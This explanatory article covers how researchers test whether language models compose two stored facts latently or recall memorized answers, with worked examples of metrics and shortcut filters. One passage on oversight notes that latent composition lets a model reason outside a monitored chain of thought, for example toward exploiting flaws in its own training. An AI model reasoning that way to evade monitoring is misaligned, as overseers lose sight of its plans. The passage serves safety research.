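# How experiments tell latent composition from memorized answers in language models

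## What it means to compose an answer rather than recall it

Some of the questions a large language model can answer require more than one fact. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", one needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. A model that replies "Yoko Ono" may have composed the answer by joining these two facts, recalled the whole answer from a sentence in its training text, or guessed. The reply is the same in each case, so researchers have been building experiments to distinguish these possibilities since at least 2020.

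In *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), every model combined two facts correctly in all cases when the prompt contained them, but in only 37–64% of cases when the model had to recall them from memory. Further controls are needed to show how the models reached their correct answers, because these percentages measure only accuracy.

### Single-hop facts and the two-hop question

A single-hop fact is one stored relation between two entities, such as "the performer of Imagine is John Lennon". The answer to a two-hop question follows from two single-hop facts, the second of which starts from the entity where the first ends. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) splits "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" into two triplets: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono).

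| Symbol | Name | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | head entity | "Imagine" |
| r1 | first relation | performer of |
| e2 | bridge entity | John Lennon |
| r2 | second relation | spouse of |
| e3 | answer entity | Yoko Ono |

The two facts are then r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, and the answer to the two-hop question is r2(r1(e1)) = e3. The inner function comes first and gives the performer, and the outer function then gives the performer's spouse. The question contains the head entity and both relations but not the bridge entity, which whoever answers has to supply.

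A model can take facts from its prompt, the text a user gives it, or from its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous body of text and picks up most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Experimenters use it to teach a model synthetic facts, which are invented facts that no earlier text can have contained. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020), an early experiment on the language model BERT, pointed out that questions combining two facts from the weights are hard because the model sees neither fact when asked and has to remember both.

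Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the "Imagine" question to illustrate its effect. A model that writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon, whose spouse is Yoko Ono" has written down the bridge entity, John Lennon, and can use that text to work out the rest. Models that must reply immediately with only the name fail far more often.

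### Composition as a claim about process

Latent composition means joining two or more facts inside the model's computation without writing the intermediate answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) defines the ability similarly, as latently recalling and composing learned single-hop facts. Both definitions concern how the model reached an answer, not whether the answer is right, since a model can compose facts and still be wrong if one of them is false, or answer correctly without composing.

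A language model passes text through a stack of layers in a fixed order, and each layer works on the previous layer's output. To compose an answer, the model must identify John Lennon in one layer and use that result in a later layer to find Yoko Ono. Balesni and colleagues explain that if the fact about Lennon's marriage is stored only in layers before the one that identifies him, the model can't use the bridge entity, Lennon, to look it up. Biran and colleagues looked for this sequence with a technique that turns a model's internal state into a readable description. They often found the bridge entity in the early layers, at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine", while the answer entity appeared mostly in later layers, at the last word of the prompt. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar order in the model it examined, with the transition at the fifth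 layer.

Nothing in ordinary training guarantees such a process. The usual training objective compares the model's output with the correct text, and Balesni and colleagues note that it gives the same credit whether the model memorized the answer or worked it out in two hops. At least three other routes can therefore lead to "Yoko Ono":

- A stored answer is the composed fact itself, learned as a single item. The model treats "spouse of the performer of" as one relation and has an entry for "Imagine" under it.
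- A direct association is a learned link from head entity to answer entity that does not pass through the bridge entity. It can be as crude as a tendency to produce "Yoko Ono" wherever "Imagine" appears. A stored answer is the most exact kind, since the link depends on the relation as well.
- A guess uses part of the question only. Asked for the spouse of a performer, a model might offer the most famous spouse of a performer that it has met in its training text.

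All of these are shortcuts, meaning routes to the correct answer that do not use both facts. Several can be available for the same question. Yang and colleagues discuss the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, where the bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. Johansson's name and the country's may often appear together in training text, which would favour a direct association. The United States is also a likely guess for almost any question whose answer is a country.

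In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "reasoning" for a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far, so composing two facts through a fixed sequence of two lookups would not qualify. They also define memorization narrowly, as the near-exact reproduction of a sequence seen before. A stored answer in the sense used here can survive a rewording of the question, which they would class as "comprehension", a learned association that holds up under paraphrase. Evidence of latent composition therefore does not show that a model reasons in their sense, and a model that has not memorized an answer word for word may still be recalling it rather than composing it.

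### Three cases that test the definition

The first case is a lookup table that stores every single-hop fact and every composed answer. It answers every two-hop question and every component question correctly, and it needs the full question to find the right entry. No test of its answers to these questions could distinguish it from a system that composes, but it never combines facts, so the definition rightly excludes it.

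A table of every two-hop answer would be much larger than a table of the single-hop facts behind them. With one million entities and 100 relations, each giving exactly one answer for every entity, the single-hop facts need 100 million entries and the two-hop answers need 10 billion. This factor of 100 is a good reason to expect a model of limited size to compose at least sometimes. But a model can do well on a test with entries for only the questions in it, and test questions tend to involve famous people and places. Nwadike and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which test items or near-duplicates of them have entered the training data, so a test intended to measure reasoning measures memory instead.

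A model might also draw the inference during training and store the result. For example, it might link "Imagine" to Yoko Ono while training on a page that contains both facts, and later answer from that link. Latent composition concerns the computation that produces the answer, so this model does not compose, even though it combined the facts during training.

Psychologists face the same choice in explaining how people connect separate memories. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* describes two families of accounts. Latent composition corresponds to the first, in which the brain stores episodes separately and links them only at retrieval. In the second, the brain integrates related episodes as it learns them.

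The distinction between composing and recalling an answer affects how experimental results are interpreted. Balesni and colleagues found that a model could answer two-hop questions about synthetic facts when both facts had appeared in the same training document, and they count this as latent two-hop reasoning. They tentatively suggest that when the facts appear together, the head entity becomes directly predictive of the answer entity. If so, the model had learned a direct association and, under the definition used here, was not composing when it answered.

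In the last case, a composing route and a stored route run side by side. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) documented an example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, together with a shortcut. When they suppressed the internal features representing Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An answer that changes with the bridge entity depends on it, as composition requires. But because there is a second route, the model might have reached Austin without the first.

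When a model uses both routes, it is better to ask how much each contributes than whether the answer was composed or recalled. Lindsey and colleagues present their example as proof that the mechanism exists, and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied an automated version of the analysis to 100 prompts like the Dallas question. It recovered features for the intermediate step in 97 of them, and suppressing those features lowered the probability of the correct answer.

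Other kinds of question give different results. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, examined the layers of a small Llama 3 model for traces of the intermediate answer. When the model had to give the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, a trace of the English opposite appeared. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director appeared, even for correct answers. Across tasks, the presence of a trace was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). A missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one, because the method can decode only part of what a model represents. Even so, the results suggest that a question's two-part form does not determine how a model answers it.

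### From a correct answer to composition: four premises

A correct answer supports a claim of latent composition only together with further premises:

1. The model knows both facts.
2. It wrote no intermediate step.
3. The answer cannot be had from part of the question.
4. The model has learned no direct association from head to answer.

Premise 1 establishes that the model knows the component facts. Yang and colleagues apply the same condition in their latent composability score, which they compute only over questions whose component facts the model knows. This does not rule out a stored answer, since a model can know both facts and also have stored the conclusion. Premise 2 makes the composition latent. Premises 3 and 4 rule out other ways of reaching the answer, and they need separate evidence. Biran and colleagues, for instance, dropped questions that a model still answered correctly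 when the prompt was shortened to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This removes questions answered through guesses and cruder associations, but not those with a stored answer that the model produces only in response to the full question, so premise 3 can be true while premise 4 is false.

Premise 4 is the hardest to establish because it concerns what the model has learned, which can differ from what the training text contained, and researchers can usually inspect at most the text. In the BERT experiment of 2020, the model failed to learn a two-hop rule until the experimenters sorted the entities into groups of ten whose members all shared the same relations. The model then succeeded on head and answer pairs that it had never seen. But it had seen most of the other pairs between the same two groups, so it could have extended a direct link from similar entities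 without using the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick point to a related possibility in modern models. The model tended to show no intermediate step on tasks where one simple mapping, fitted across the whole task, came close to turning its representation of the input into its representation of the answer (r² = 0.65). The absence of two names appearing together in the training text is therefore good evidence for premise 4, but not proof.

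The argument works by elimination. If all four premises hold and the model answers correctly more often than it would by chance, composition is the only remaining explanation, unless there is a route that nobody has thought to exclude. A model can also compose when a premise fails. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, appears to violate premise 4 on the Dallas question but still composes the answer. In such cases, a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers need other evidence, such as the effects of changing the model's internal state.

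### Why the distinction matters

The distinction matters in practice when engineers correct facts. Suppose an engineer alters a model's weights so that it names a different singer as the performer of "Imagine". If the model composes, its answer to the two-hop question "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" changes to that singer's spouse. If it has stored the composed answer separately, it still answers Yoko Ono, which is inconsistent with the edited fact. Yang and colleagues note more generally that when a model has learned complex facts redundantly, editing single-hop facts will not change the conclusions that depend on them. Likewise, an engineer who removes a fact for safety or privacy may leave conclusions drawn from it in the model.

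The distinction also matters for oversight. If models could combine facts only by writing out the steps, people who read the chain of thought would have a good chance of seeing any complicated plan take shape. A model that composes latently can do some of that work without writing it down. Balesni and colleagues warn against two mistakes: treating stored answers as composition, which overstates what a model can work out without writing, and treating a failure in an artificial experiment as a general limit, which leads to too much trust in the written reasoning. They also doubt that trivia questions are a good stand-in for the reasoning that worries safety researchers, such as a model working out how to exploit a flaw in its own training. The facts needed for that reasoning may be in the prompt, or be far more prominent in the weights than whom a singer married. They suggest a more direct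 test, in which a model attempts a harmful task while a second model monitors its chain of thought.

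## Checking that the model knows each fact separately

A model that has never learned who performed "Imagine" will usually fail to name the performer's spouse, but that failure doesn't show whether it can combine facts. Experimenters therefore ask three questions: who performed "Imagine", who John Lennon's spouse is, and who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. The first two, single-hop questions form the knowledge check, which is meant to establish premise 1, that the model knows each fact. Premise 2, that the model wrote no intermediate step, depends on what the model writes before it answers the two-hop question.

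### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested several sizes of GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models from 2020, on a set of questions called Compositional Celebrities. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* credits Press and colleagues with formalizing the observation that models fail two-hop questions despite knowing both facts.

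Each question asks for a fact about the country or year in which a celebrity was born. Yang and colleagues list 17 question types with 8,693 questions in all. Fourteen types ask about the country, such as its capital, currency, telephone calling code or name in Russian. The other three ask who was US president, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature, or who won the Masters golf tournament in the birth year. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024), a later study that reused the country questions, counted 117 countries among the intermediate answers.

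Press and colleagues wanted questions that were unlikely to appear in training text. A page about a singer often gives her country of birth, and a page about the country may give its calling code, but hardly anyone has reason to write down the calling code of a singer's birthplace. They assumed this without searching the text. When Yang and colleagues did search, they found the celebrity and the answer in the same document for most of the questions.

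The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose single-hop questions it gets right:

compositionality gap = (both single-hop answers right, two-hop answer wrong) ÷ (both single-hop answers right)

Later papers describe the denominator loosely. In their text, Khandelwal and Pavlick define the gap as a proportion of examples, which could mean all examples, but they plot it as a proportion of the examples whose single-hop questions the model solves. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Composition Collapse* as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy, which is a difference between two rates. These versions can give very different numbers for the same answers.

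For GPT-3, the gap did not shrink as the models grew. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that larger models improved faster on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 20 of 100 two-hop questions and answers 5 of those 20 correctly, while a large model knows both facts for 60 and answers 15 of them. The large model answers three times as many, but each model misses 75% of the questions whose facts it knows, so the gap is the same. The survey concludes that the ability to reason does not depend on model size.

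This conclusion does not hold for all newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap fell from 72% to 39% between the smallest and largest Llama 3 models, and from 74% to 49% across the OLMo 2 family. The gap shrank more slowly as models got larger, and it did not shrink between the Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Unlike the original test, theirs used short input-output pairs instead of full questions and included arithmetic and translation as well as factual recall. They also did not filter out shortcuts, so the smaller gap could partly reflect larger models having memorized more answers.

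### Latent composability and a worked example

Latent composability measures success instead of failure, and it adds conditions that the original gap did not have. Yang and colleagues first remove questions that the model may have guessed and outputs that contain written steps or lists of candidates. The score is then

latent composability = C ÷ K

where K is the number of remaining questions for which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly, and C is the number of those K questions for which it also answers the two-hop question correctly. If the filters remove nothing, latent composability and the compositionality gap add up to 100%.

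An invented example shows what the condition changes. A model attempts 1,000 two-hop questions, and the filters remove none of them.

| Result of the knowledge check | Questions | Two-hop answers correct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts known | 600 | 150 | 25% |
| At least one fact missing | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |

The raw accuracy is 19%, the latent composability is 25% and the compositionality gap is 75%. Dividing the 450 failures by all 1,000 questions would instead give a gap of 45%.

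In the 40 correct answers with a missing fact, the model most likely used a shortcut, such as a stored answer or a guess, because it cannot have joined two facts if it lacked one. Two other explanations need to be ruled out first. The knowledge check may have marked a fact as missing when the model had it. Or the model may have reached the right answer from a wrong fact. For example, if the question asks for the currency of the country where an actor was born, and the model has Austria instead of Germany, it will still arrive at the euro.

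Subtracting the 10% from the 25% as a shortcut rate, which leaves 15% for composition, is valid only if shortcuts work equally often in both groups, and they may not. The 600 questions tend to concern more famous people, about whom the model is more likely to have stored the composed answer, so their shortcut rate could be higher. It could also be lower, if the model mostly guesses when it lacks a fact.

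Subtraction also assumes that no question can be answered both by a shortcut and by composition. Suppose instead that shortcuts would succeed on a share s of the 600 questions and composition on a share c, that the two are independent, and that the model is correct whenever either one succeeds. Then 25% = s + c(1 − s), which gives c = (25% − s) ÷ (1 − s). A shortcut rate of 10% gives a composition rate of about 17%, a rate of 20% gives about 6%, and a rate of 25% gives zero. We can't determine s from the 400 other questions, so their 10% is best treated as a sign that shortcuts exist in the set.

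Comparing two models raises a further problem, because each has its own K. Imagine that a small model knows both facts for only 200 of the questions, nearly all about very famous people, and composes 30% of them. It would appear to beat the model in the table. Yet the larger model might answer 80 of those same 200 questions, or 40%, and lose ground only on the 400 more obscure questions that the small model never had to face. Yang and colleagues therefore also compute a comparative version:

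comparative latent composability of model A = C_A ÷ K_shared

Here K_shared is the number of questions whose facts every compared model knows and that the filters keep for all of them, and C_A is the number of those that model A answers correctly. On this measure, larger models did slightly better than smaller ones of the same family. The unchanging gap in GPT-3 was measured on different questions for different models, so it may obscure some improvement of this kind. A drawback of the comparative score is that the weakest model determines which questions count, so adding a very weak model can change the scores of all the others.

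An experimenter who controls the training can avoid most of this by teaching the model nearly every fact. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, and tested composition with questions such as when a person's closest friend was born. Their models still failed to compose when single-hop accuracy had reached 97%, so missing facts can explain very little of the failure.

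### How the knowledge check can go wrong

A correct single-hop answer doesn't prove that the model knows the fact. The model may have guessed a likely country, or it may recall the fact only when the question is worded a particular way. Yang and colleagues reduce the second risk by using the same phrase, such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", in both the single-hop and two-hop questions. The check therefore tests the wording that the model will have to handle in the two-hop question, although it tests that wording only once.

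Yu and colleagues measured the effect of a stricter check. They required the model to answer each component question correctly on its own and to give consistent, correct answers when asked for each fact in several paraphrases. The paraphrase requirement removed 15–44% of the cases that had passed the component questions. Without it, the overall failure rate was 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher, depending on the model. A loose check can therefore make a model look worse at composing facts than it is, because some apparent failures to combine facts are failures to recall them.

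Large differences remained after the stricter check. On questions needing two facts, three models that reliably recalled about equally many facts (88–90%) failed in 0%, 12% and 47% of cases. These rates rest on only 17 to 25 cases per model. The questions also ask which of two events came first, so they have no bridge entity, and guessing would be right half the time, which is why Yang and colleagues left comparisons out of their own test. The result is good evidence that models with equal knowledge can differ in how well they combine facts, but it doesn't measure latent two-hop composition.

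A strict check can also leave too few cases to analyze. Yu and colleagues tested three pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and fewer than five cases passed for each number of facts.

Scoring is another source of error, because entities have several names. Yang and colleagues take the accepted names from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They convert the names and the model's output to lower case, strip accents, articles and punctuation, and accept the output if any of the names occurs in it as a whole word or phrase. But such lists include some unexpected names, such as "Bear" and "Karnak" for the golfer Jack Nicklaus, and in lower case the alias "US" is the same as the pronoun "us".

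How a faulty list of accepted names affects the score depends on which name the list covers. The second single-hop question and the two-hop question have the same answer, so they share a list. If that list lacks the form of the name that the model prefers, the model is usually marked wrong on both questions, and the case drops out of K instead of counting as a failure to compose. A list that accepts too much is a worse problem, because a wrong answer can then be marked correct on both questions and counted as a composition that never happened. Yang and colleagues discard facts that every open model in their study failed, after finding that either the list was faulty or the fact was obscure.

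In their test on real facts, Balesni and colleagues have GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference answer instead of checking it against a list of accepted names. They instruct GPT-4o to treat the reference as true even if it disagrees. This method can accept correct names that a list would omit, but the score then depends on another model's judgment.

Even with perfect scoring, selecting for premise 1 may select against premise 4, that the model has learned no direct association from head to answer. This is the most serious weakness of the check. A model tends to know best the facts that its training text repeated most often, and these concern famous people and places. Composed facts about famous entities are also the most likely to have been written out somewhere. For example, more pages name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" than the spouse of the performer of a forgotten B-side.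 Requiring correct answers to many paraphrases probably strengthens this bias, because it keeps the facts that the model has learned most thoroughly.

Yang and colleagues try to separate latent composition from memorized answers by choosing pairs of facts that are each probably well known but unlikely to appear together in ordinary writing. For instance, many people share a birth year, and few biographies mention who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry that year. Checking that the model knows each fact cannot show whether the two appear together in its training text.

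### Excluding written steps

Models trained to follow instructions tend to write out intermediate steps. A model asked for the national anthem of the country where a college is located may name the country first and then use it to produce the answer. It would then be composing the facts through text rather than latently, so experimenters have to prevent or detect this.

The simplest way to keep a model from writing out its reasoning is to tell it to give only the answer. Yang and colleagues turned each question into a sentence with a blank and added the instruction "Write down only what goes in the blank." They tried several formats by hand and found this one the most effective. Balesni and colleagues asked for a single noun phrase without any reasoning. Press and colleagues used examples in the prompt to fix the form of the answer, but Yang and colleagues avoided examples because the choice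 of examples can bias the result.

With open models, an experimenter can also control the output itself. When Balesni and colleagues tested open models on synthetic facts, they let the models output only words belonging to one of the possible answers. This leaves little room for written reasoning, but it also rules out many wrong answers, so the models' accuracy has to be compared with the accuracy of guessing from the same list.

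Reasoning models need more care because they have learned to produce a long chain of thought before the visible reply. If the reasoning mode can be turned off, the experimenter should turn it off and confirm that it stays off. A short visible answer doesn't prove that it is off, because some providers hide the reasoning text. Balesni and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their test on real facts because they could not always suppress the chain of thought.

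Khandelwal and Pavlick included two reasoning models, allowing up to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models' figures measure performance with written steps, so they are not comparable to latent scores.

Since instructions sometimes fail, Yang and colleagues also inspect the outputs and discard any case where a correct output names the bridge entity before the answer. For example, one model, asked for an anthem, wrote that the correct answer was India before giving "Jana Gana Mana". A model writes from left to right, so text that comes after the answer can't have helped to produce it. Yang and colleagues therefore count it as a success when a model names Linus Pauling as the laureate and then adds the birth year that links him to the person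 in the question.

Some researchers discard outputs that list several candidate answers. One model answered a question about an anthem with a numbered list of "O Canada", "The Star-Spangled Banner" and "God Save the Queen". A scorer that looks for the right name anywhere in the output would mark this list correct whether the question was about an American, a Canadian or a Briton.

The rule about the bridge entity has two gaps. It searches for known names, so it can miss a step that refers to the bridge in other words. Yang and colleagues also apply it only to correct answers, so if the model writes down the bridge and then gives a wrong answer, the case stays in K as a failed latent composition, even though the model was not composing latently. In the worked example, suppose 30 of the 150 correct outputs named the bridge first. Discarding them gives 120 ÷ 570, or 21%. If another 20 outputs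 named the bridge and then gave a wrong answer, discarding those as well would give 120 ÷ 550, or 22%. The difference is small here, but it grows as a model ignores the instruction more often.

### Chain of thought as a positive control

A positive control is a condition in which an experiment should succeed if its parts are working. Here the experimenter asks the same two-hop questions but lets the model write out its steps. If the model answers correctly, it understood the question, could retrieve both facts in that setting, and gave the answer in a form that the scorer accepts. A failure without written steps is then hard to blame on a misunderstood question, a missing fact, or the answer's format.

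In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o composed the facts for 92.8% of the questions with chain of thought and 7.6% without it. Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step "only internally" did not help, so the benefit seems to come from having the bridge entity in the text rather than from a prompt to reason carefully. Yu and colleagues found that chain of thought recovered 70–75% of the failures that remained after their stricter knowledge check.

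Letting models write out the steps is a particularly useful control when the knowledge check is weak. Balesni and colleagues tested their models' knowledge of synthetic facts with the same questions used in training, so a perfect score could have come from memorizing those questions. But the models also did well on new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, so they must have been able to use the facts beyond the training questions.

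Failures with chain of thought are harder to interpret. When Balesni and colleagues removed the examples of written reasoning from the training of a Llama 3 model, its accuracy with chain of thought fell sharply but its single-hop accuracy held up, so it had the facts but was worse at working through them in writing. In the test by Yang and colleagues, however, 96% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's chain-of-thought failures came from naming the wrong bridge entity. Because the score covers only questions whose single-hop facts the model had answered correctly, this suggests that the knowledge check passed some facts the model could not reliably reproduce.

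A model that succeeds with chain of thought may not have needed the steps it wrote. If it has stored "Yoko Ono" as the answer, it can still write a sentence about John Lennon first, and Balesni and colleagues note that written reasoning does not always reflect what led to an answer. A model that answers correctly at once but fails when it works through the facts may well have stored the answer, but Yang and colleagues found almost no such cases in their filtered set.

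## Guessing the answer from part of the question

A model can know both facts about "Imagine", write no intermediate step, and still name Yoko Ono without joining the facts, because part of the question may be enough. Premise 3 rules this out. Part of a question can give away the answer in three ways:

- A popular-answer guess relies on the wording of the relations. The phrase "the country of" makes "the United States" a likely reply, whoever the question is about.
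- A head-entity guess relies on the name in the question. It comes from a crude direct association, such as one between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono.
- A name clue reveals the bridge entity. If the question is about the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, the word "Washington" points to the United States, even for a model that knows nothing about the university.

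When the model uses a name as a clue, it still goes through the bridge entity, but it guesses the country from the name instead of remembering it. It then recalls that country's anthem. An experimenter who looked for a representation of the United States inside the model would probably find one whether the model had guessed the country or remembered it.

### Two-passage questions that needed only one

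Researchers first found these problems in reading comprehension, where each question comes with passages that contain the facts. HotpotQA, a set of 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia, was meant to require facts from two paragraphs. In its standard test, each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones, called distractors.

In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately and takes its answer from the one that seems most likely to contain it. The model cannot combine facts from different paragraphs, yet it scored 67 F1, less than three points below the best system of the time. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer, on a scale up to 100. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. It is meant to require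 two paragraphs, one that identifies the animal as the bonobo and another that gives its old name. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, and it gives the old name, pygmy chimpanzee.

People could also answer with part of the evidence missing. Graduate students scored 87 F1 with all ten paragraphs, and a different group scored 82 without one of the two necessary paragraphs. Min and colleagues then examined 100 questions whose two paragraphs share a bridge entity, and judged that only 27 required both. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example. Another 26 contained a superfluous condition, such as a description of a company's founder when the company had only one founder. Eight asked for a single fact, and four had faulty answers.

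They also cut each question to five tokens, starting from the question word. The model's score fell only from 67 to 52, although a fragment such as "What government position was held" leaves out who held the position. The model could often find the answer in the paragraphs from its expected type alone.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, found similar weaknesses in HotpotQA and in WikiHop, a dataset that gives a list of candidate answers with each question. A model that scored each sentence separately picked one containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions and 66% of WikiHop questions, compared with 5–7% for a random choice. These figures somewhat overstate how many questions the model could answer, since one sentence can contain several plausible answers. But a second model, which saw only the question and the candidates, chose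 correctly on 60% of WikiHop questions, about as often as some published systems that read the passages. In one example, the question asked about a person's employer, and only one candidate was an organization.

### Building questions whose parts depend on each other

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) responded in *MuSiQue* by building about 25,000 questions from single-hop questions, so that they could test each link before using it. They wanted the questions to require "connected reasoning", in which each step needs the answer to the previous one.

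One of their questions asks who succeeded the first president of Namibia. Its parts are "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba). To test whether the second part depends on the first, they remove Nujoma's name from the second part and give it to a trained model with the relevant paragraph and nine distractors. They reject the pair if the model can still find Pohamba. They also reject pairs whose first part a model can answer without any paragraph.

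Lengthening the chain makes a question harder for a model that composes but not for one that guesses from the last step. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability p when it has the previous answer, and answers the last step correctly with probability r when it doesn't. If steps are independent, working through k steps succeeds with probability pᵏ, while skipping to the last step succeeds with probability r for any k. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, working through two steps succeeds more often than skipping (0.64), but working through four succeeds less often (0.41). Test builders need r to be well below pᵏ.

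Only 26.5% of the second parts passed the filter, compared with 74.5% of the first parts. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test on the finished questions with newly trained models, 79% of second parts and 88% of first parts passed. The filter removed most of the disconnected questions, but the new models could still answer about a fifth of the remaining second parts without the bridge.

Any filter of this kind depends on the model that does the guessing. Min and colleagues saw this when they replaced HotpotQA's distractors with paragraphs chosen to mislead their single-paragraph model. Its F1 score dropped from 67 to 47, but recovered to 60 after training on distractors chosen the same way. One model may guess an answer that another cannot, so researchers who study latent composition usually run the test on the model they are evaluating.

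### Shortening the question

When a model answers from memory, with no passages to remove, the experimenter can remove part of the question instead and see whether the model still gives the right answer. Biran et al. and Yang et al. both do this but remove different parts.

| Test | Shortened prompt | Missing part | Guess it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biran and colleagues | "The spouse of the performer is" | Head entity | Popular answer |
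| Biran and colleagues | "The spouse of Imagine is" | First relation | Head entity |
| Yang and colleagues | "In the year the person was born, the Summer Olympics were hosted in…" | Head entity | Popular answer |
| Yang and colleagues | "In the year, the Summer Olympics were hosted in…" | Whole description of the bridge | Popular answer, from the second relation alone |

Biran and colleagues start with 82,020 two-hop questions and give each model both shortened prompts for each question. If the model produces the correct answer from either one, they remove the question for that model. This removes 10–14% of the questions, leaving between 70,334 and 74,056 depending on the model. From these, they select the questions on which the model passes a knowledge check.

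Dropping "Imagine" from the prompt leaves nothing that identifies the song. If the model still answers "Yoko Ono", it is probably naming a well-known spouse of a performer. Dropping "the performer of" instead leaves a prompt that asks for the spouse of a song, which makes no sense, so the same answer suggests that the model associates the title with Yoko Ono. This second prompt may also reveal some guesses based on names. For example, "The national anthem of the University of Washington is" still contains the word "Washington", which could lead a model to answer "The Star-Spangled Banner".

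Yang and colleagues say they use the method of Biran and colleagues, but neither of their own prompts contains the head entity. Without Scarlett Johansson's name, a prompt can't show whether the model links her to the United States. Their two prompts test how far the wording leads the model to a popular answer, with and without the mention of a birth year. They handle guesses based on the head entity separately, by removing questions whose head entity and answer appear together in a large collection of training text.

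Yang and colleagues also write that Biran and colleagues "overlook subject-object shortcuts", which are links from the head entity to the answer. This misdescribes the method, because Biran and colleagues state that they use the prompt without the first relation to catch a high correlation between the head entity and the answer. A fair but narrower criticism is that they don't check the training text, and that their test misses a stored answer that the model gives only to the full question.

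Shortened prompts can also miss guesses because each one tests only part of the question, and Biran and colleagues look only at the model's most probable continuation. Suppose Yoko Ono is the model's third choice after "The spouse of the performer is" and its second choice after "The spouse of Imagine is". Neither prompt gives the correct answer, so the question stays in the set. But the full question contains both cues, and together they might make her the first choice. The model would then answer correctly without using John Lennon as an intermediate step.

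### Guessing a country from a name

Neither of Yang and colleagues' shortened prompts contains a name, so they test separately whether names hint at the answer. They do this for two relations, the country where a university is located and the country where a person was born. They ask GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to list the countries that the name alone suggests. For a university, they ask whether the name contains a place or a word from a language used in particular countries. For a person, they ask about the first name and the surname separately. If either model lists the correct country, they remove the question.

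The remaining questions contain uninformative or misleading names. For example, the International Graduate School of English is in South Korea, and Natalie Portman was born in Israel. A model that guesses from names would usually get these wrong, so a correct answer is better evidence that it knows where the university is or where the person was born.

The test's weakness is that a model told to guess from a name may use what it knows about the person. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could list Japan for Shohei Ohtani because it has learned that he was born there, and the filter would then remove him even if his name gave no clue. The filter can also keep names that do give clues, because a newer model may recognize patterns that these two models miss. Filtering also removes many questions. After all the filters, only 166 of the 7,232 questions in the set have a country as the bridge, so results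 for those questions rest on a small and unusual group of universities and people.

### Real compositions that the filters discard

A model may compose an answer that it could also have guessed. Suppose it works out that Scarlett Johansson was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted that year's Summer Olympics. If it also replies "the United States" when the prompt leaves out her name, the filter discards the question even though the model composed the answer. Yang and colleagues accept this loss because they can't tell from the model's answers to these prompts whether it composed or guessed.

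The problem is subtler when the first relation is removed. Given "The spouse of Imagine is", a model might read this as a carelessly worded question about the song's performer, identify John Lennon, and answer "Yoko Ono". The model would have supplied the missing relation and composed the two facts, but the test would count the answer as a head-entity guess.

These losses matter little to researchers who want to know whether a model can compose at all, because the remaining successes are still evidence. They matter more when researchers want to measure how often it composes. For example, a model might compose the answers to 50 of 100 questions and never guess on the full question. For 20 of the 100, it would also give the right answer to a shortened prompt. If it composed 10 of those 20, removing all 20 leaves 40 successes out of 80, so the rate stays at 50%. If it composed 16 of them, because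 facts about famous countries are easier to combine, the rate falls to 34 out of 80, or 43%.

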